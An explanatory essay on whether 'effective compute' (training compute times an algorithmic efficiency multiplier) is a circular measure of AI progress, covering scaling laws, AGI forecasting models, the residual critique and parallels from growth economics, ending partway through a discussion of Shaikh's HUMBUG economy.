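# Is effective compute a circular explanation of AI progress?

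## What is effective compute, and how do forecasters use it?

Effective compute is a measure that combines two sources of AI progress, the amount of computation used to train a model and the quality of the training algorithms. A developer can double effective compute by doubling the computation, or by keeping the computation fixed and finding a training method that needs half as much for the same result. Forecasters extrapolate effective compute to predict when AI systems will reach a given ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Critics call it circular because researchers measure the quality of the algorithms by the same abilities that forecasters use it to predict.

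### Training compute and scaling laws

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes a large body of data and adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network's outputs. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single operations such as additions or multiplications. Training compute, T, is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and that T for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 4× a year over the last decade. Both growth rates are estimates, but they describe operations that physical chips perform and a developer can count.

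More compute tends to buy better performance in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates training compute to performance for one fixed recipe, meaning one combination of network design, training method and data. For language models the usual score is the loss, which records how badly a model guesses the next word of a text, so lower is better. A much-used law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, has the form

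L = L₀ + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and a and b are constants. L₀ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Ten times as many parameters shrinks the middle term to about 46% of its size, and ten times as much text shrinks the last term to about 52%. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, a developer can estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it.

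### What a better algorithm does to the curve

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea in its Gradient Updates newsletter with a plot of capability, C, on the vertical axis against the logarithm of T on the horizontal axis. A fixed recipe gives a rising line. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left of the old one.

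On a logarithmic axis, a fixed distance stands for a fixed ratio. Suppose the older recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some test score and the newer one needs 2 × 10^24. The newer recipe then has an efficiency multiplier, A, of 5. The older recipe is the reference algorithm, and A is how many times more training compute it would need to match the newer one. (Many papers call A the compute-equivalent gain.) Effective compute is the product:

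E = A × T

A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP on the newer recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and should get the capability that the older recipe would reach with five times the compute. Capability C is a function of effective compute E, written C = F(E), where F is the reference algorithm's curve of capability against compute.

The drawing assumes that the lines are parallel, so that A is 5 for both small and large runs, which the newsletter acknowledges is a simplification. "Algorithm" is also a loose word for what moves the line. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, moved it. Filtering the training data also moves it, though that is not an algorithmic change in the ordinary sense.

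Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define A as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given capability. Their simple example is the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The compute needed to match it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5× a year. They add that a fuller account would look beyond loss at what models can do.

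For that, researchers need another measure of C, and two are common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model, fitted to its results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organization METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

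### From image recognition to forecasts of AGI

The best-known early measurement of A comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) worked out how much compute successive networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each reached that score. They calculated the compute used by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Most of the saving came from the number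 of passes, which fell 22-fold, while the operations per pass only halved.

The 44× saving depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30×. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The saving also varied by task. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold saving in only three years.

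Hernandez and Brown then multiplied this saving by the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018 that compute grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at the AlexNet level grew 25-fold, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They interpreted this figure by comparing the compute needed to train 2018's models with the compute needed to scale up 2012's models to the same abilities, using more compute, parameters and data, some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody trained the scaled-up 2012 models, so that side of the comparison is hypothetical, and Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

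They also saw that the comparison works poorly for new abilities. Scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They warned that in extreme cases the multiplier becomes too large to mean much, and recommended looking at the whole scaling curve instead.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used effective compute to forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system from comparisons with the human brain, and gave a 10% probability that all the comparisons were much too low, as Epoch AI explains in a summary. Cotra then counted expected algorithmic progress as additional compute. The median date was 2050,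 according to the history of forecasts in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2023) extended Cotra's framework to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could do essentially all of them as well as a human professional, which is what artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means. Davidson's best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Davidson defined effective compute as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

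At half a factor of ten per year, the gap takes eight years to cross. Once Davidson let AI speed up the research itself, the best-guess answer fell to about five years, and a simulation that varied all the uncertain inputs gave a median of about three. The median date for AGI was 2043, against 2053 on Davidson's reckoning for Cotra's framework. (Effective compute has since grown faster than either of them expected, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts.)

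All of this assumes, as Davidson says explicitly, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that every later algorithmic improvement only reduces that amount. Davidson's median estimate of the amount needed was 10^36 FLOP. Anyone who thinks AGI needs an idea that did not exist in 2020, and that no amount of hardware could replace, will reject the calculation at this step.

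Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates the compute threshold from a scaling law instead of from the brain. The threshold is the compute at which a human judge would need to read a long sample of a model's output, by default about the length of a scientific paper, to tell it reliably from an expert's. The model compares that threshold with the projected product of A and T for each year. On the default settings, Epoch AI reported a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Several inputs came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI warned against reading the results as the authors' considered views.

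*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, relies more heavily on effective compute. It treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for tracking capability, meaning that once a forecaster knows its value, no other information about training inputs should improve the prediction. The paper acknowledges that this approach reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses improvements whose value varies with scale.

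Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, which was their single most likely year at the time. The forecasting model behind it drew on METR's time horizon, adjusted for the growth of compute and for AI's contribution to its own development. The AI Futures Project's successor model, the AI Futures Model (December 2025), combines the two approaches. It extrapolates the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" (an AI that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff) would require, and then simulates when effective compute will reach that level.

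### Who still uses it

Effective compute is still central to current forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept it in the August version of the AI Futures Model, though they no longer trust the time horizon alone to set the threshold. They now also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. By November the group's forecasts had moved sharply earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that outperforms teams of the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

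Simpler models also use effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. METR lists two key uncertainties, which are how to measure algorithmic progress (A in the notation above) and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate (roughly F). That leaves T as the only part of the forecast that can be counted directly.

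In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. They conclude that slower growth in compute would slow growth in the time horizon proportionally. Cunningham and colleagues use A and T as the inputs to capability in a model of AI that improves itself. By their calibration, if a one-unit rise in ECI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress would start to accelerate without further growth in outside inputs. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%.

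### The arithmetic of a forecast

Most of these models add a good deal of machinery, but the core fits on one line. Suppose some ability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If T and A each grow by a constant factor every year, E grows by the product of the two factors, and the wait is

years = log(1,000) / log(growth of T × growth of A)

If T grows 4× a year and A grows 3×, E grows 12× a year and the threshold is about 2.8 years away. If A grows 10× a year instead, E grows 40× and the threshold is about 1.9 years away. Both growth rates for A are within the range of expert opinion. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, and the Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

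| Yearly growth of A | Yearly growth of E, with T at 4× | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 4× | 5.0 |
| 2× | 8× | 3.3 |
| 3× | 12× | 2.8 |
| 10× | 40× | 1.9 |
| 60× | 240× | 1.3 |

Disagreement about T changes the date much less. With A at 3×, raising the growth of T from 4× to 5× a year brings the date forward by only about three months, whereas raising A from 3× to 10× brings it forward by eleven. The date therefore depends heavily on A, the hardest quantity to observe.

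The threshold is another problem, and arguably a bigger one. Davidson thought the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks could plausibly be anywhere from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million. If effective compute grows 12× a year, closing that gap would take anywhere from eleven months to more than seven years. The threshold is also in units of the reference algorithm's compute, so nobody can check it directly either.

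A developer can calculate T from its own records, but nobody can measure A directly. Researchers infer it by finding two models of equal capability and comparing the compute that went into them, and Lifland and colleagues note that effective compute can't be defined without an underlying capability metric. A skeptic can therefore say that "capability rose because effective compute rose" means only that capability rose. Whether effective compute explains AI progress or just restates it in units of FLOP depends on whether a multiplier that researchers measure on one set of models and tests also holds for others, including models not yet trained.

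## Is the link between effective compute and capability true by definition?

The link is true by definition if the multiplier A is calculated from the same capability score it is used to explain. For any model with capability C and training compute T, A can be chosen so that C = F(A × T) holds exactly. Because this works for every possible score, the equation doesn't explain why the model got the score it did. If A is instead estimated separately, such as from a comparison between smaller models, the equation predicts the new model's capability, and that prediction can be wrong.

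### A fit that cannot fail

Take a released model with capability C and training compute T. A researcher chooses a curve F for the reference algorithm, rising steadily with compute, and reads it backwards. Write F⁻¹(C) for the compute at which the reference algorithm would reach capability C. The multiplier is then

A = F⁻¹(C) / T

and when the researcher puts this A back into the formula, T cancels:

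F(A × T) = F(F⁻¹(C)) = C

All that remains is that the model's capability equals itself. The same steps work for every model ever released, so long as the curve rises high enough to include its score. They also work for almost any curve. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60 on some test, and a later model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 80. The earlier model serves as the reference, with A = 1. The later model's multiplier then depends entirely on how steep a curve the researcher assumed:

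| Points the reference algorithm gains from ten times the compute | Compute it would need to score 80 | The later model's A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^29 FLOP | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10^27 FLOP | 10 |
| 20 | 10^26 FLOP | 1 |

Each row fits both models perfectly, but in the top row most of the improvement comes from better algorithms, while in the bottom row all of it comes from compute.

This proof is a reconstruction, and the critics who appear below each make only part of the charge. Cunningham and colleagues describe the practice that invites it. Researchers tend to estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that growing compute does not explain. By convention, they suppose that some index of capability would track T if algorithms stood still, propose

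C = A × T

and calculate A as C/T. This is the backward reading above with the simplest possible curve, in which capability just equals effective compute. It makes A a residual, the part of an outcome left over after subtracting the measured causes, and economists estimate the growth of productivity in the same way.

A residual also includes whatever nobody measured. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used around five times less training compute for similar performance. If that were a monthly rate of progress, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Epoch AI doubts that the figure reflects genuine progress. The two companies may have differed in skill or data, and an error in either estimate of training compute would also end up in A.

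Cunningham and colleagues have a different complaint about C = A × T, which is that it is wrong. They cite Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, who trained older and newer recipes at a range of sizes and found that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues offer another equation:

C = min(A, T) × T

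Here a better algorithm helps only as far as there is compute to exploit it. Suppose the true A stays at 1,000 while T grows from 10 to 20 to 40 in some arbitrary unit. Capability is then 100, 400 and 1,600. A researcher who assumes C = A × T divides each capability by T, gets 10, 20 and 40, and wrongly concludes that algorithms doubled in quality with each generation.

Both equations fit all three models exactly, but their predictions differ if compute stops growing. If T stays at 40, the researcher expects A to double again and capability to reach 3,200. Under the other equation, capability stays at 1,600. One more model would show which prediction is right, so C = A × T can be tested once someone commits to a value of A in advance.

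### When no amount of compute would be enough

The definitional worry came up in a forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They estimated how much AI progress could follow if AI took over AI research, and they measured that progress in years of effective compute growth. Effective compute had recently grown about 10× a year, so a 1,000-fold increase counted as three years of progress. They concluded that progress over one year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new way of building AI.

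One reader was confused by the description of this exception as massive progress without a significant increase in effective compute. The reader asked whether an increase in capabilities isn't an increase in effective compute "by definition". The reader suggested that the description could still make sense if the compute the old paradigm would need might be "infinity", because no amount would let the old paradigm catch up.

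The reply imagines a new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A tenfold gain in efficiency within that paradigm is about 3.3 doublings, which the old paradigm could match only with about 10^10 times the compute. So the same progress counts as a factor of ten by one reference algorithm and ten billion by the other. The reader was right that, for a fixed reference algorithm, a more capable model has more effective compute. But how much more depends on the reference algorithm as well as the model's own, so a forecast of effective compute is incomplete unless it names the reference algorithm.

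The reader's "infinity" also points to a gap in the definition. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an algorithm's performance levels off, the multiplier may be undefined above that level. Multipliers for scores just below that level are not much more useful, because they can be enormous. Suppose the reference algorithm can never score above 80, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance, so that it scores 60, 70, 75, 77.5 and so on. A new recipe that scores 79.8 with the compute that gave the reference algorithm 75 has a multiplier of about 44,000, and one that scores 80 has no multiplier. Davidson's assumption that enough compute would have produced AGI with 2020 algorithms rules this case out.

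Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar point in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. If LSTMs stopped improving on some benchmark, switching to transformers could count as a million-fold gain in effective compute even if the two differed little in what they could do.

Larsen mainly objects to the use of effective compute in AI companies' safety policies, where companies use it to help decide when they must run more thorough tests. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements to training techniques, tracked by measures such as loss. Larsen objects that this does not say which techniques count as the baseline or at what scale to compare them. OpenAI set a threshold of a twofold increase and, according to Larsen, did not define the term. Larsen proposes dropping the unit and having companies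 retest after, say, every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark, instead of after every doubling of effective compute.

That proposal comes close to the charge of circularity, because it treats effective compute as a roundabout way of stating a benchmark score. But in the post, Larsen objects that the concept is ambiguous and never calls it circular. Larsen also considers the argument that effective compute is worth keeping because companies can manipulate benchmark scores more easily than operation counts. Larsen replies that effective compute depends on a benchmark anyway, so a company could make its model do badly on that benchmark and report no increase in effective compute.

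### Defining, estimating and predicting

"Circular" can mean three things here, and they deserve different responses.

Every version of the definition of A mentions capability. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) both define effective compute in terms of equal performance. This is not a problem on its own. The definition of a car's fuel economy mentions distance, and a driver can still use last month's figure to predict how far the next tank will go.

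Hernandez and Brown separated the factor they stipulated from the one they might have got wrong. They defined the capabilities of interest narrowly enough that the growth in training compute applied "by definition", and then argued that their measured gain in efficiency was probably too low for those capabilities.

"Circular" can also mean that researchers estimate A from the same results they then use A to explain. This is the vicious kind of circularity. If they calculate a model's multiplier by dividing its score by its compute, then "the model scored well because its algorithms were efficient" adds no information beyond the score. The problem comes from the procedure, and researchers can avoid it by estimating A on other models or another test.

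The remaining complaint concerns forecasts, which use past values of A to predict future capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues do this when they forecast the time horizon under a slowdown in compute. Such a forecast may be badly wrong, but it is not true by definition, because the future time horizons are not yet available to fit.

That protection lasts only as long as the forecaster doesn't adjust A to fit the results. Suppose a forecast assumes that A will triple next year, and the new models turn out less capable than predicted. The forecaster can admit that the forecast was wrong, or say that algorithmic progress must have been slower than expected and lower A until the formula fits. If the forecaster lowers A, it becomes a residual again.

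*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who also builds trading systems, criticizes forecasters for not checking their methods. One example is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of AI progress, which splits the growth in effective compute from 2019 to 2023 into yearly rates and extends them to 2027. Saks points out that Aschenbrenner set aside no period on which to test the method. This is a fair reason to have less confidence in the projection, but it doesn't support the charge of circularity, which is that no test could exist. Saks proposes such a test, which would reconstruct each forecast using only what its author knew at the time and score it against what has happened since.

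### Two recipes

An example shows which part of the link is empirical. Recipe X scores 60 on a test after training with 10^25 FLOP, and recipe Y scores 60 after training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With X as the reference algorithm, Y's multiplier is 5. A developer then trains Y with 10^25 FLOP, and it scores 70.

That model has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If capability depends only on effective compute, X would also score 70 if somebody trained it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because the researcher measured A where both recipes scored 60, and nobody has trained X at the new scale.

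Suppose somebody does run it, and X scores 66. Five times the compute then raised X's score by six points, compared with ten for Y. If X keeps improving at that rate, it needs about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach 70, so Y's multiplier is 5 at a score of 60 and about 15 at 70. The researcher could still describe the two recipes accurately with a multiplier that rises with scale, but would have to withdraw the claim that Y is "five times as efficient".

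Suppose that, instead of comparing the recipes at 60, the researcher assumes that X gains ten points for every fivefold increase in compute, and has a single result for Y, the 70. On the assumed curve X reaches 70 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so A is 5 again. This time the claim that X would score 70 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP just repeats the assumption about X. No score for Y could have counted against the method, because the researcher would have reported a different multiplier for each one, such as about 11 for a score of 75 or 0.2 for a score of 50.

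Both procedures give A = 5, and a table of published multipliers would not distinguish them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, yields a measured compute saving that does not act like extra compute. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, as Epoch AI recounts. Setting aside the lost 3%, that is a multiplier of about 33. Taken literally, this multiplier would mean that a developer who used all of BERT's training compute on the same method would have 33 times BERT's effective compute and a much better model. But the method depends on having a better model to copy. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reach the existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't give anyone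 a higher level for 10^25 FLOP. It concedes that the definition of effective compute "breaks down somewhat" here.

For ordinary changes of recipe, researchers can run the comparison directly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does this for optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training. The researchers train models of several sizes with each optimizer, giving each size the amount of compute that suits it best. They join neighboring results with straight lines, find the compute at which the baseline optimizer would reach the same loss as the new one, and divide that by the compute the new one used to get a multiplier. This multiplier is not a residual, because the baseline's curve comes from the baseline's own training runs. Each size gets its own multiplier, which shows whether the saving is constant. Beyond the smallest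 and largest runs, the researchers extend the nearest line, so multipliers there are partly guesses.

Developers rarely publish anything like this for the largest models, because it would mean spending a lot of money on an obsolete recipe. Epoch AI notes that data on released models doesn't show what GPT-4 would have been like with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. That missing run corresponds to X at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

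### What a single multiplier has to get right

For any two recipes, write C_X(T) and C_Y(T) for the capability each reaches with compute T. Wherever the two curves cover the same range of capability, there is some multiplier A(T) for which

C_Y(T) = C_X(A(T) × T)

Gundlach and colleagues call a function like this the compute-equivalent gain function, and its value at one chosen point the compute-equivalent gain multiplier. (They use the reference algorithm's compute as the input, but the idea is the same.) The function only describes two curves. To make predictions, a forecaster replaces it with a single number, which has to satisfy four conditions. The derivation is a reconstruction, though researchers have questioned each condition separately.

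**The saving must be the same at every scale.** If A(T) is always 5, the two curves are parallel on a logarithmic axis. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that if researchers knew a saving was constant, they could measure it once, at whatever size was cheapest. If it varies, they need runs at many sizes.

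The condition also implies that doubling A has the same effect on capability as doubling T. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this symmetry. They use Epoch AI's data to get a slope of about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. They warn that the two effects could differ if some improvements work better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes that progress shifts the line without changing its slope, and leaves the direct test to future work.

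Choosing a performance threshold also means choosing a scale, because a higher score takes more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that Hernandez and Brown's low AlexNet threshold makes progress look slower than a higher one would.

**The multiplier must be the same on every measure of capability.** Suppose Y's multiplier is 5 on a mathematics test. If one number is enough, X with five times the compute must match Y not only on mathematics but also on coding, translation and everything else. Two models with equal effective compute would then have the same strengths and weaknesses. Larsen gives chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a counterexample. It improves performance on tasks but doesn't change the loss, so its multiplier is more than 1 when measured by task performance and 1 when measured by loss. Larsen expects the difficulty to grow if developers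 build systems that reason better and recall facts worse.

**It must not depend on the reference algorithm.** Suppose recipes Y and Z have multipliers of 5 and 20 relative to X. If both multipliers are constant at every scale, Z has a multiplier of 4 relative to Y. Changing the reference from X to Y divides every multiplier by 5 but doesn't change the growth rate of A, just as switching from miles to kilometers doesn't change a car's percentage gain in speed. So this condition holds whenever multipliers are constant at every scale. When they aren't, it can fail badly. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for the same series of models, multipliers grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% a year relative to ordinary transformers.

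**Savings must multiply.** If a better optimizer saves 2× and better data saves 3×, the two together must save 6×. This holds when each change moves the curve by a fixed distance whatever else is in the recipe, which is often not the case. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the savings from individual changes multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together saved only 7.9×.

Forecasters need this condition when they add up separate estimates for different kinds of improvement, as Aschenbrenner does. Saks lists the independence of those components among the projection's untested assumptions. Forecasters don't need the condition if they compare each year's complete recipe with the previous year's and the savings are constant across scale. They can then multiply the yearly multipliers together without further assumptions.

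Any of these four conditions can fail, and an experiment can show it. Accepting all four is therefore a substantial claim about how neural networks learn.

### Counting the unknowns

The same question can be put as a matter of arithmetic. A fitted model can fail only if there are more results than numbers for the researcher to adjust. Suppose a researcher knows the training compute and one score for each of 30 models, and assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

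C = a + k × log(A × T)

The researcher must estimate a, k and the multiplier for every recipe except the reference recipe, whose multiplier is 1. The more models share a multiplier, the more results remain to test the equation.

| What the researcher assumes about A | Numbers to estimate | Results left over, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own | 31 | none |
| Each company has its own in each year (5 companies, 3 years) | 16 | 14 |
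| Each recipe has its own, and developers trained each of 10 recipes at 3 sizes | 11 | 19 |
| All models share one steady yearly rate of growth | 3 | 27 |

The top row is the circular case, and the situation there is worse than having no results to spare. With 31 unknowns and 30 results, infinitely many combinations of a, k and A fit perfectly, which is why three different curves could fit the two models in the first table. In the bottom row a single model that scores far off the line counts against the equation. (Leftover results are no help if compute and the release date rise together so closely that nobody can tell their effects apart, which is a separate problem.)

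Testing each model on several benchmarks makes it possible for the equation to fail even when every model has its own multiplier, but it doesn't test the role of compute. With 30 models and four benchmarks, there are 120 scores. The researcher needs 29 multipliers and a separate a and k for each benchmark, or 37 numbers, which leaves 83 results to test the fit. When A is free for each model, A × T can take any value, so the researcher could replace it with a bare ability score and get an identical fit. The 83 results therefore test whether one number per model is enough to account for four benchmarks, not whether training compute had anything to do with that number.

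To learn about compute, researchers have to restrict A, and most published estimates do so by assuming that all models share one trend. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much the performance of image-recognition models improved with extra compute and with each year. From this, they calculated that algorithms take just under nine months to deliver the same gain as a doubling of compute. This claim covers all the models at once, so it can be wrong.

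It is probably wrong, at least in detail. Epoch AI says that one of its own earlier estimates used a trend that depends only on time, which implies that every company has software of the same quality. It calls this "clearly false", since some companies have better algorithms and data than others. A tautology could not be false in this way. Giving each company its own multiplier in each year would be more realistic, but fitting those multipliers would use up more than half of the 30 results in the example above.

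## How have other sciences handled quantities inferred from their effects?

Scientists often infer a quantity from the effects it is meant to explain, and economists, biologists and physicists have all had to answer the charge that this is circular. Their best answers came from measuring the quantity in another way, or from identifying possible results that would have contradicted it. Growth economics is the closest parallel to effective compute, because economists also calculate their central quantity as a residual, and critics still dispute what it means.

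### The residual in economic growth

An economy can produce more because it has more workers and machines, or because it uses them better. Robert Solow separated the two in a 1957 paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. An aggregate production function is an equation that gives a whole economy's output from its total capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and labor. Solow called any shift in this function technical change and calculated it as

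residual growth = output growth − s × capital growth − (1 − s) × labor growth

where s is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If output grows 4% a year, capital 5% and hours of work 1%, and s is 0.35, then capital accounts for 1.75 points of the growth and labor for 0.65. The remaining 1.6 points are the residual.

In Solow's American data, output per hour of work rose from 62 cents in 1909 to $1.275 in 1949, at constant prices. The index of technical change rose 81% over the same period. Dividing $1.275 by 1.81 gives about 70 cents, which is what an hour would have produced in 1949 without technical change. More capital therefore explained only 8 of the 65 extra cents, and technical change the rest.

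Solow could calculate the weight s from income statistics because he assumed that a machine's owner is paid what the machine adds to output. The corresponding weight in AI is the slope of F. Researchers have no such statistics for it, so they have to find it by training one recipe at several sizes.

*Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) found that output per head roughly quadrupled between the 1870s and the decade to 1953, while labor and capital per head, combined, rose only 14%. This left a residual, a productivity increase of about 250%, which Abramovitz called "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth".

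Those figures weight labor and capital by their relative earnings in the 1920s. With weights from the 1870s, when capital was more expensive relative to labor, inputs per head rose 44% and productivity only 175%. Abramovitz thought the 175% figure was too low, because output should also have been valued at 1870s prices. The choice of reference period affects measured productivity much as the choice of reference algorithm affects A.

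Abramovitz also suspected that part of the residual was uncounted input, such as spending on education, health and research. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued in 1967 that careful measurement of inputs would account for most of the residual. Even ordinary inputs are hard to measure. In a slump, factories stand idle, so output falls faster than the recorded stock of machines and the residual drops, even though no technical knowledge has been lost. Solow made a crude correction for this using the unemployment rate. In AI, spending on trial runs is also an input that ends up in A unless someone counts it separately.

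### Joan Robinson's objection

Economists can measure labor in hours, but forklift trucks and factory floors have no natural common unit, so they add up their money values instead. Joan Robinson objected in 1953, in *The Production Function and the Theory of Capital*, that this makes the theory circular.

A machine that will earn $100 a year for ten years is worth about $772 if investors expect a 5% return and about $614 if they expect 10%. The machine is the same, but the "quantity of capital" has fallen by a fifth because the rate of profit rose. An economist who then uses the quantity of capital to explain the rate of profit has assumed the answer. Valuing the machine at its cost doesn't help, because its cost includes profit for the firms that supplied the parts.

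Defenders of the production function mostly replied by narrowing their claims. An appendix to Trevor Swan's *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956) takes up Robinson's questions but offers only "some very artificial assumptions" that would avoid the main difficulties. One was that capital is like a Meccano set, whose pieces owners could rebuild into any machine at no cost. In 1962, Paul Samuelson tried to show that the aggregate function was a fair simplification of an economy with many kinds of machine. Critics then proved, as Shaikh recounts in *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, that the simplification holds only if every industry uses capital and labor in the same proportions. Samuelson conceded in 1966.

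Most economists kept using the function anyway. In his blog post *Reactions to Solow's Choice*, Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, still defends Solow's growth model as solid theory and accuses Robinson of political motives. That doesn't settle what unit capital should be measured in.

Robinson's objection applies to effective compute but not to training compute, which can be counted in FLOP without knowing what the resulting model can do. In the earlier example, recipe Y had a multiplier of 5 at a score of 60 and about 15 at 70, so a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as either 5 × 10^25 or about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, depending on whether a researcher compares the recipes at 60 or 70. The size of the input therefore depends on the output, as the machine's value depends on the profit rate. Assuming that every saving is the same at every scale removes the problem, but only by assumption,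 as Swan's Meccano set does.

### The HUMBUG economy

Anwar Shaikh showed in 1974 that production functions' extremely close fit to the data, which had been the one strong argument for them, was not evidence in their favor.

National accounts divide all output into wages and profits, so this equation is true by definition:

Q = wL + rK

Q is the value of output, L is labor, K is the value of capital, w is the average wage and r is the rate of profit. Write q for output per worker and k for capital per worker. The equation then implies that

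growth of q = [(1 − s) × growth of w + s × growth of r] + s × growth of k

Solow's formula has the same form, with the residual in place of the part in square brackets. The residual therefore always equals a weighted average of the growth of wages and of the profit rate, whatever the technology. If s also stays constant, adding up the yearly changes gives

q = B × c × k^s

where B accumulates the residual growth and c is a constant. Economists know this equation as the Cobb-Douglas production function. They had taken its success as evidence about technology, but any data with constant income shares will fit it.

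Shaikh invented an economy whose data points spell the word HUMBUG when output per worker is plotted against capital per worker, and gave it the profit shares from Solow's American data. Between 1915 and 1916, output per worker rises from 0.60 to 0.80 with no change in capital per worker, so Solow's method gives 33% technical progress in one year. Between 1917 and 1918, output per worker falls back to 0.60, and the method gives a loss of 25%. After Shaikh divided out these swings, the remaining points fitted a Cobb-Douglas function almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.993 (1 is a perfect fit). The exponent on capital was 0.34, the average profit share Shaikh had put in.

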